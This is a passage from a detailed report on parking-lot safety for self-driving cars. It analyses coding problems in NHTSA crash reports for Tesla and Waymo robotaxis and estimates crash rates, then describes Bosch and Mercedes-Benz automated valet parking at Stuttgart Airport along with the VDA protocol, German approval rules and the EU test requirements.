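| June 2026 | Parking lot | Parking Lot | Backing | SUV reversed into robotaxi |
| June 2026 | Alley | Street | Stopped | Car reversed into robotaxi |

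A search for "Parking Lot" would find three of the four crashes in lots. It would miss the crash in which a car came out of the wrong end of an aisle, perhaps because Tesla treated the junction of two aisles as an intersection. Tesla had better grounds for coding the alley as a street, since the US manual on traffic signs does the same. In other operators' data, the search could also return crashes outside parking lots, because NHTSA's definition of "Parking Lot" includes parking bays along ordinary streets.

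The movement code in *Report 13781-15342* is plainly wrong. Tesla selected "Backing" for the robotaxi, but gave its speed as 0 mph and wrote that it had stopped behind the SUV before the SUV reversed. Anyone searching for robotaxis that reversed into things would find this report alongside the one about the kerb, and would blame the robotaxi in both.

Some fields make a crash look more serious than it was. Tesla marked the robotaxi as towed after the SUV backed into it, which moved the report into the five-day category, although nobody was hurt and no airbag went off. A fleet operator may tow a lightly damaged car because no driver is there to take it home, or because a sensor needs checking. Tesla's updated report on the chain also wrongly listed an airbag deployment and a tow until Tesla corrected it.

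All five reports give the type of driver or operator as "None", although a safety monitor was in the car in both the chain and the kerb crashes. NHTSA defines "None" as having no responsibility for any of the driving, and Tesla may have reasoned that this applies to a monitor. But a researcher who used this field to select driverless cars would include Tesla's supervised ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have, lists differences in how operators code driverless operation among the main pitfalls in the data.

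Researchers can also remove parking lot crashes without meaning to. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts crashes by roadway type to help choose scenarios for safety tests. After a first count, it drops every crash in which the other party was backing, parking, parked or stopped, or in which the other party's movement was left blank. This is reasonable for research on moving traffic, but it would probably remove all five Tesla reports, because two involve a chain and a kerb, which have no movement to record, and the other three involve a car backing up.

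The "Within ODD?" (operational design domain) field should help to show whether a company had designed its system for parking lots. Tesla answered "Yes" in all five reports. Waymo also answered "Yes" for a car that was parked in a lot when it and another car collided, and for a car that had stopped in a lot before a collision with a heavy truck. Neither company can therefore excuse a failure in a parking lot by saying that lots are outside its system's ODD.

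The company itself decides whether the car was within its domain, and the form has no field for the domain's limits. One company could define its domain as everything inside a line on a city map, while another lists particular lots, hours and types of entrance, and both would answer "Yes". A company that answered "No" would face the question of why the car was there. NHTSA also lets companies ask to keep this answer confidential, along with the account of the crash and the name of the software version.

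### Crash rates off the road

NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so crash rates are hard to calculate, and the agency advises caution in comparing companies. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and year, but not how many of those miles were in parking lots.

The missing figure matters a great deal. Of the seven crashes in which Tesla's robotaxis touched something while driving themselves, three happened in lots or alleys and four on streets. If a share s of the mileage was in lots and alleys, the rate there, compared with the rate on streets, was

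(3 / s) / (4 / (1 − s)).

| Share of miles in lots and alleys | Contacts per mile, compared with streets |
|---|---|
| 2% | 37 times as many |
| 5% | 14 times as many |
| 10% | 7 times as many |

With only seven crashes, the result is also very uncertain. At a 5% share, moving one crash from the lots to the streets would lower the figure from 14 to 8, and moving one the other way would raise it to 25. Still, the rate of contacts in lots and alleys is well above the rate on streets in every row. The three contacts in lots and alleys were also generally slower, at 1, 2 and 6 mph, compared with 4 to 27 mph on streets.

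A comparison with human drivers is harder still, because the usual human figures come from police reports. Police databases typically leave out crashes on private property such as lots, garages and driveways, according to Teoh and colleagues, who left out robotaxi crashes in those places too to keep the comparison fair. They also excluded incidents they did not consider crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. Their study therefore doesn't measure safety in parking lots, but it is good evidence that on public streets, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police.

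Including parking lots would have changed little under their method, because so few parking scrapes are serious enough to report to the police. They judged only 7% of the backing crashes to be police-reportable or possibly so. Waymo also compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets. NHTSA separately estimates deaths and injuries in crashes off public roads through its Non-Traffic Surveillance system, but those estimates would not include a crash that bent a bumper and injured no one.

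One way to compare drivers without mileage data is to look at the types of crashes they have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this, using a national sample of police-reported crashes for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, it uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that treats vehicles that were hit but not at fault as a rough sample of traffic. If a group of drivers hits others much less often than it gets hit, it is probably safer than average in that situation.

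The same reasoning roughly applies to backing. Every crash where one vehicle backs into another counts once as backing and once as being backed into, so the two totals are equal for all drivers together. In NHTSA's data, automated vehicles backed into other vehicles 10 times and were backed into 191 times. Companies had to report both kinds of crash at the time, so the $1,000 threshold did not distort the ratio. Automated vehicles therefore seem to back into others far less often than human drivers do. But part of the difference must come from how robotaxis spend their time. They often wait where others reverse, and they seldom need to back out of a parking space because most of their stops are at the kerb. A fair comparison would count crashes per reversing manoeuvre.

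### Failures without a collision

Since the order covers only physical impacts, a robotaxi can block a parking lot for an hour without producing a report. The public usually learns of such failures because somebody films them.

In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco lot where Waymo parked its cars complained that the empty cars were honking at one another at night. Waymo said it had recently added a feature that sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed too close. The feature was a sensible response to the most common parking crash in NHTSA's data, and Waymo said it had worked well in the city. But in a lot full of Waymo's own cars, each one that backed up could set off the horns of the cars around it, so Waymo changed the software.

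In December 2024, a passenger in Arizona filmed his Waymo circling a parking lot while he asked a support agent on the phone to stop it. Waymo later said it had fixed the problem with a software update. In April 2025, another Waymo got stuck in the drive-through lane of a restaurant in Santa Monica, California, and held up the customers behind it.

None of these looks like a failure to detect an object. The honking cars correctly detected a vehicle reversing towards them. The car in Arizona apparently drove each lap without hitting anything, so it would have passed a test that scored only collisions and smoothness. The problem was its route, and the software needed a way to detect that the trip was making no progress.

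Waymo had trained its cars specifically for parking lots. Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*, an article from the company's earlier years, describes mock parking lots on a 91-acre site at a former air force base in California. Staff there reversed cars out of spaces, walked into the robotaxis' path and carried large objects that changed their outlines. Engineers studied how the cars responded and revised the software, for example to make the cars creep past the walled enclosures around dumpsters in case a shopping trolley or pedestrian suddenly emerged.

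Waymo also mapped whole lots in advance. According to Popular Science, the maps showed the drivable areas, the angle of the parking spaces, which suggests the direction of traffic, and places where the car should stop even though no sign required it. They also marked service areas behind shops as off limits and included a second route in case something blocked the first.

Waymo's years of practice in parking lots count against the simplest version of the training hypothesis, in which developers teach cars to drive on streets and then release them into lots. However, the article does not give the share of training data for Waymo's neural networks that came from lots, so those networks could still have learned mostly from streets.

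The exercises also tested less than a real trip would. Staff staged encounters with cars, trolleys and pedestrians to test whether a robotaxi could get past the next few metres safely. Such tests could miss honking, which appeared when dozens of robotaxis shared one lot, and circling, which appeared only over several laps. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep running into situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

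Robotaxi companies could measure these failures without waiting for a passenger's video. A robotaxi records its position throughout the trip, so a company could publish how often its cars took more than, say, five minutes to leave a parking lot, and how often a person had to help them leave.

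## Automated valet parking at Stuttgart Airport

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz offer automated valet parking in one building at Stuttgart Airport. The driver gets out near the entrance, and the empty car drives to a space, then comes back when the driver asks for it. The companies prepared the building for driverless cars and limited the operational design domain to it, whereas robotaxis have to cope with parking lots much as the owners left them.

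The airport's automated valet parking is in P6, a multi-storey garage that the parking company APCOA runs. In November 2022 Bosch announced that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) had approved the system for commercial use there. Bosch's *World first* describes it as the first Level 4 parking function with such an approval. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had held a special permit since 2019 to park development vehicles without human oversight at the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) notes that the new approval covered customers' cars, but only in P6.

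The first eligible cars were certain S-Class and EQS models built since July 2022 whose owners had activated a service called Intelligent Park Pilot. The EQE saloon followed in August 2023, according to CarSifu's *Driverless parking for Mercedes‑Benz EQE saloon* (2023). Mercedes-Benz's *Next step in driverless parking* adds the E-Class saloon and estate and two electric SUVs. Bosch and APCOA also planned to equip 15 more German garages from 2023, at first with up to four spaces each, according to Traffic Technology Today's *Highly automated parking rolls out across Germany*. These announcements cover launches and plans, so they don't show whether the service still runs in 2026.

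### Tasks in the building and in the car

In P6, Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the driving corridor, and the car steers, accelerates and brakes based on the information it receives. Robotics and Automation News (2020) reported that Bosch was, for the first time, using cameras in the building to detect lanes and obstacles.

VDA's *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, a protocol that the German car industry association published in March 2023, describes the messages that pass between the garage and the car in this kind of system. It builds on ISO 23374, the international standard for automated valet parking, and covers type 2 systems, in which the building guides the car. The companies' announcements do not describe the messages used at Stuttgart. Bosch supplied several of the protocol's definitions, but the Stuttgart installation may differ in its details.

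| Task | Building | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the space and the route | Does it | No part |
| Locating the car | Measures its position | Estimates its movement between measurements |
| Detecting people and obstacles | Does it | Not required |
| Planning the path | Does it | May work out the timing |
| Steering, accelerating and braking | Sends instructions | Carries them out |
| Stopping for danger | Withdraws permission to drive | Brakes when it has no valid permission |

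### One parking operation

Bosch's description of the service and the VDA protocol together give this sequence:

1. The driver books a space in an app, leaves the car in the drop-off area and confirms that no people or animals are inside. The car checks that its doors, windows and boot are closed, that it has no trailer, and that it has enough energy to drive for 30 minutes or 5 km.
2. The car connects to the garage's network and flashes a code with its indicators. The building reads the code to confirm which car it is talking to.
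3. The building assigns a space, measures the car's position and sends it either a path to follow or direct commands for acceleration and steering.
4. While the car drives, the building checks the way ahead and sends a new permission to drive every tenth of a second.
5. If an obstacle appears, the car brakes to a stop. It continues once the way is clear.
6. In the space, the car secures itself against rolling, shuts down and disconnects.
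7. When the driver asks for the car, the manufacturer's server wakes it, usually over the mobile network. The building then guides it to the pick-up area in the same way.

The building uses the flashing code in step 2 to identify which car in its camera image it is connected to over the network. Without the code, it could send one car commands meant for another, a problem that a robotaxi doesn't have. The car flashes its left indicator for 0 and its right for 1, with a pause between digits. The shortest code has eight digits, which gives 256 combinations and takes 3.4 seconds at the recommended speed.

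People can also stop the cars. The VDA calls for at least one manual stop device, in the garage or at a separate location. A car moving at up to 10 km/h must stop completely within three seconds of the command. The car also aborts the drive if somebody pulls a door handle or if a passenger who stayed inside touches the steering wheel.

### Permission to drive

Each permission sets a direction, a maximum speed, limits on how sharply the car may turn, and an expiry time. VDA allows the whole system at most one second between measuring the scene and starting to brake. The building may use 650 milliseconds of this to process its measurements, the network 30 and the car 200, which leaves

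1,000 − 650 − 30 − 200 = 120 milliseconds

in which the car may drive on one permission. A new one arrives every 100 milliseconds. If every part of the system used its full allowance, a single lost message would make the car start braking. After ten seconds without a valid permission, the car ends the drive, and the operator has to start a new one or move the car some other way.

At the protocol's top speed of 10 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres in that one second and another 1.5 metres while braking, for a total of 4.3 metres. At 5 km/h the total is 2.0 metres.

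The expiry time guards against the kind of timing fault that may have caused Xiaomi's parking failures. In the VDA protocol, the building compares its clock with the car's every 100 milliseconds and shortens the permission if the difference is uncertain. If it can't estimate the car's time at all, it must not send permissions. A timing fault should therefore leave cars stranded in the aisle, which is inconvenient but much safer than letting them drive using old measurements.

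This protects the car from missing or late messages, but not from wrong ones. If the building's sensors fail to detect an obstacle, the permissions still arrive on time, and the car keeps driving because it doesn't have to look for obstacles itself.

### Preparing the garage

VDA says garages shouldn't use chains, which have caused so much trouble for Waymo, because a valet parking system might not classify chains or ropes as obstacles. Anything that closes off an area should be larger. VDA's protocol also limits speed bumps to 8.5 cm, because higher ones could cause false detections, and recommends lighting above 20 lux. The building's sensors must cover the entire driving zone without blind spots. Staff have to check the conditions, remove objects that block the way, and close areas that the system can't handle, such as a snow-covered roof deck.

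An operator that closely controls the building has less need for a system that recognises every barrier an owner might put up. The pillars and ramps in P6 are the same every day, so the system encounters far less variety than a robotaxi. This reduces distribution shift without additional training data. Bosch did not explain in its announcement how it trained or tested its obstacle detection.

How much the system has to detect depends on who else uses the garage. ISO 23374 distinguishes exclusive traffic, where barriers keep out people and ordinary cars, from mixed traffic. With exclusive traffic, the system doesn't have to detect unexpected objects, but the operator must keep the floor clear of anything that could damage the car, such as objects larger than a golf ball. With mixed traffic, the car must normally stay at least 1 metre from people and other vehicles in its direction of travel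 and 40 cm from those to the side. Above 5 km/h it must also keep 40 cm from walls, pillars and parked cars, so a car 1.95 metres wide would have to slow to 5 km/h in any gap narrower than 2.75 metres.

Sensors in the building can detect pedestrians who are hidden from the car. Suppose someone steps out from behind a pillar 3 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 km/h. The car needs 4.3 metres to stop, so it would hit them. A camera on the far side of the pillar could have detected the person early enough for the building's system to slow the car. A car that relied on its own sensors would have to slow down at every pillar in case someone was behind it.

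Even so, the system may not be able to avoid every collision in mixed traffic, according to the protocol. One of its examples is a parked car that suddenly pulls out when the driverless car is already close, much like the crashes where human drivers reversed into robotaxis.

### How the rules define the place

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes Germany's usual procedure for Level 4 vehicles. The KBA first approves the vehicle, then a state authority or the motorway company approves the area where it will operate, and finally the owner registers it. This procedure suits a shuttle on a fixed route better than a private car that drives itself only in certain garages.

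Section 1h of the Road Traffic Act provides a separate route for valet parking. It covers automated functions that a manufacturer activates after a car is registered. KBA's *Subsequent activation of automated / fully automated driving functions* sets out where these functions may park a car. The manufacturer defines the parking areas, which must be open to the public and separated from street traffic by structures or other devices. Vehicles may reach these areas only through dedicated entrances and exits, and parking bays along a road do not qualify.

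A private driveway would fail the first of these conditions, while a supermarket lot might meet all of them, depending on how it joins the street. These conditions are more practical than the American definitions because an engineer can check them by looking at the site.

The German approval also covers the building's equipment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Valet Parking (AVP)* (2023), Germany's delegate told a UN meeting in January 2023 that the applicant was responsible for the infrastructure as well as the car, and that the approved system used a private communication network. The applicant is therefore responsible if a camera in the garage stops working. By contrast, if Waymo has mapped a shop's parking lot, the shop owner can still hang a chain across it without telling Waymo. Denmark's delegate asked whether a competitor would have to install a second set of equipment in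 the same garage and whether the two could interfere, but Germany had no experience with this yet.

By June 2024, the ministry had counted one system approved under section 1h and one expansion of an approved system. In its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* of February 2026, the industry association Bitkom was still asking for changes to make Level 4 functions workable in private cars.

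EU Regulation 2022/1426 already covered automated valet parking, but manufacturers could sell vehicles with this feature only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission now considers it appropriate to lift this limit, starting with valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted on 3 March 2026, adds the safety requirements and tests that the Commission wanted in place first.

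The amended definition covers parking systems with or without equipment in the building. The manufacturer chooses the top speed to suit the site, up to 30 km/h, three times the limit in the VDA protocol. The manufacturer also specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Several of the tests use situations similar to those in which other parking systems have failed.

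| Failure elsewhere | Closest EU test |
|---|---|
| Tesla's Summon drove with snow on its cameras | Testers cover a sensor that watches the car's path |
| Summon hit posts and parked cars near its space | Testers place the smallest relevant object around the car before it starts |
| Human drivers reversed into robotaxis | Testers move an object towards the side of the car |
| Waymo and Tesla robotaxis hit chains | No specific test |
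| Waymo's cars drove into moving gate arms | No specific test |

A system could pass the second test by detecting a small child and still miss a thin bollard. Another test uses objects that are hard for the system's sensors to detect, such as ones with little contrast against the background. A chain could be one of them. The approval authority can also request extra scenarios from the places where the system will operate. Whether the tests would reveal the failures in the last two rows therefore depends on who chooses the objects.

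The EU text is stricter than the VDA protocol about collisions. It requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that are in, or move into, its path in the direction of driving, and it lists no exceptions for collisions that a good driver could not avoid. To comply, a manufacturer may have to make its cars drive very slowly wherever someone could be hidden.

The amendment relies on UN steering and braking regulations for the car's hardware, but these do not determine which car parks are suitable. UN delegates were still working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The valet parking rules do not depend on that regulation, so manufacturers can use the Commission's rules in the EU regardless of how the UN text treats parking facilities.

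### Valet parking with the car's own sensors

A car can also drive itself using only its own sensors, as Tesla's Summon does over short distances. In China, XPeng introduced a feature in 2021 that records a route through a garage while the owner drives it, then repeats the route on later visits. XPeng launched the feature as driver assistance, with the owner still in the car.

The main advantage of this approach is that the car can use any garage where its software works, without the owner having to install anything. With Bosch's approach, a driver needs both an eligible car and an equipped garage. If Bosch and APCOA had completed their first plan in full, the 15 additional garages in Germany would have offered at most 60 spaces in total. Bosch's longer-term aim was to equip several hundred garages worldwide, which would still leave out nearly all car parks.

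Who pays also depends on where the sensors are. If they are in the garage, the owner pays for them, along with a network and computers. This makes sense at a busy airport, where many cars share the equipment, but would be poor value in a village car park with ten spaces. If the sensors are in the car, every buyer pays for them, although most new cars already have cameras for other purposes.

Preparing the building makes testing much easier. In a garage with 500 spaces, testers could drive a car into and out of every space in 1,000 drives. At three minutes each, that would take 50 hours, and they could repeat the test after each software update. Nobody can do this for a car that may enter any garage in the country. But a fault in the building can stop every car at once, unlike a broken camera on a single car.

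### Approval and crash rates

The KBA's approval is evidence that the companies followed a safety process and met the regulator's requirements, but it doesn't measure how often the system crashes. Bosch's announcement doesn't give a crash rate, and the ministry's figures only count approved systems.

VDA suggests that the building's collision prevention should meet safety integrity level 2 of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment. For equipment in continuous use, this means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or one per 20 million drives of three minutes each. The target covers only random hardware faults, so it would not include a case where the camera works but the software overlooks a shopping trolley. For that kind of problem, VDA refers developers to a separate standard, ISO 21448.

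Measuring the crash rate directly would be slow but feasible. Summon had 97 reported crashes, or about one per 20,600 sessions if there were 2 million sessions. To show with 95% confidence that valet parking had a lower rate per drive, an operator would need about 62,000 drives in a row without a crash. If each of the 60 planned spaces had one customer a day, the cars would make 120 drives a day and reach that number in about 17 months.

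The operator would also know about more of its crashes than Tesla does, because it doesn't have to wait for owners to complain. VDA requires video of the car's surroundings throughout every drive and recommends keeping the records for at least a week after the owner gets the car back. An operator that checked these records for collisions could publish a crash rate that included even scraped bumpers.
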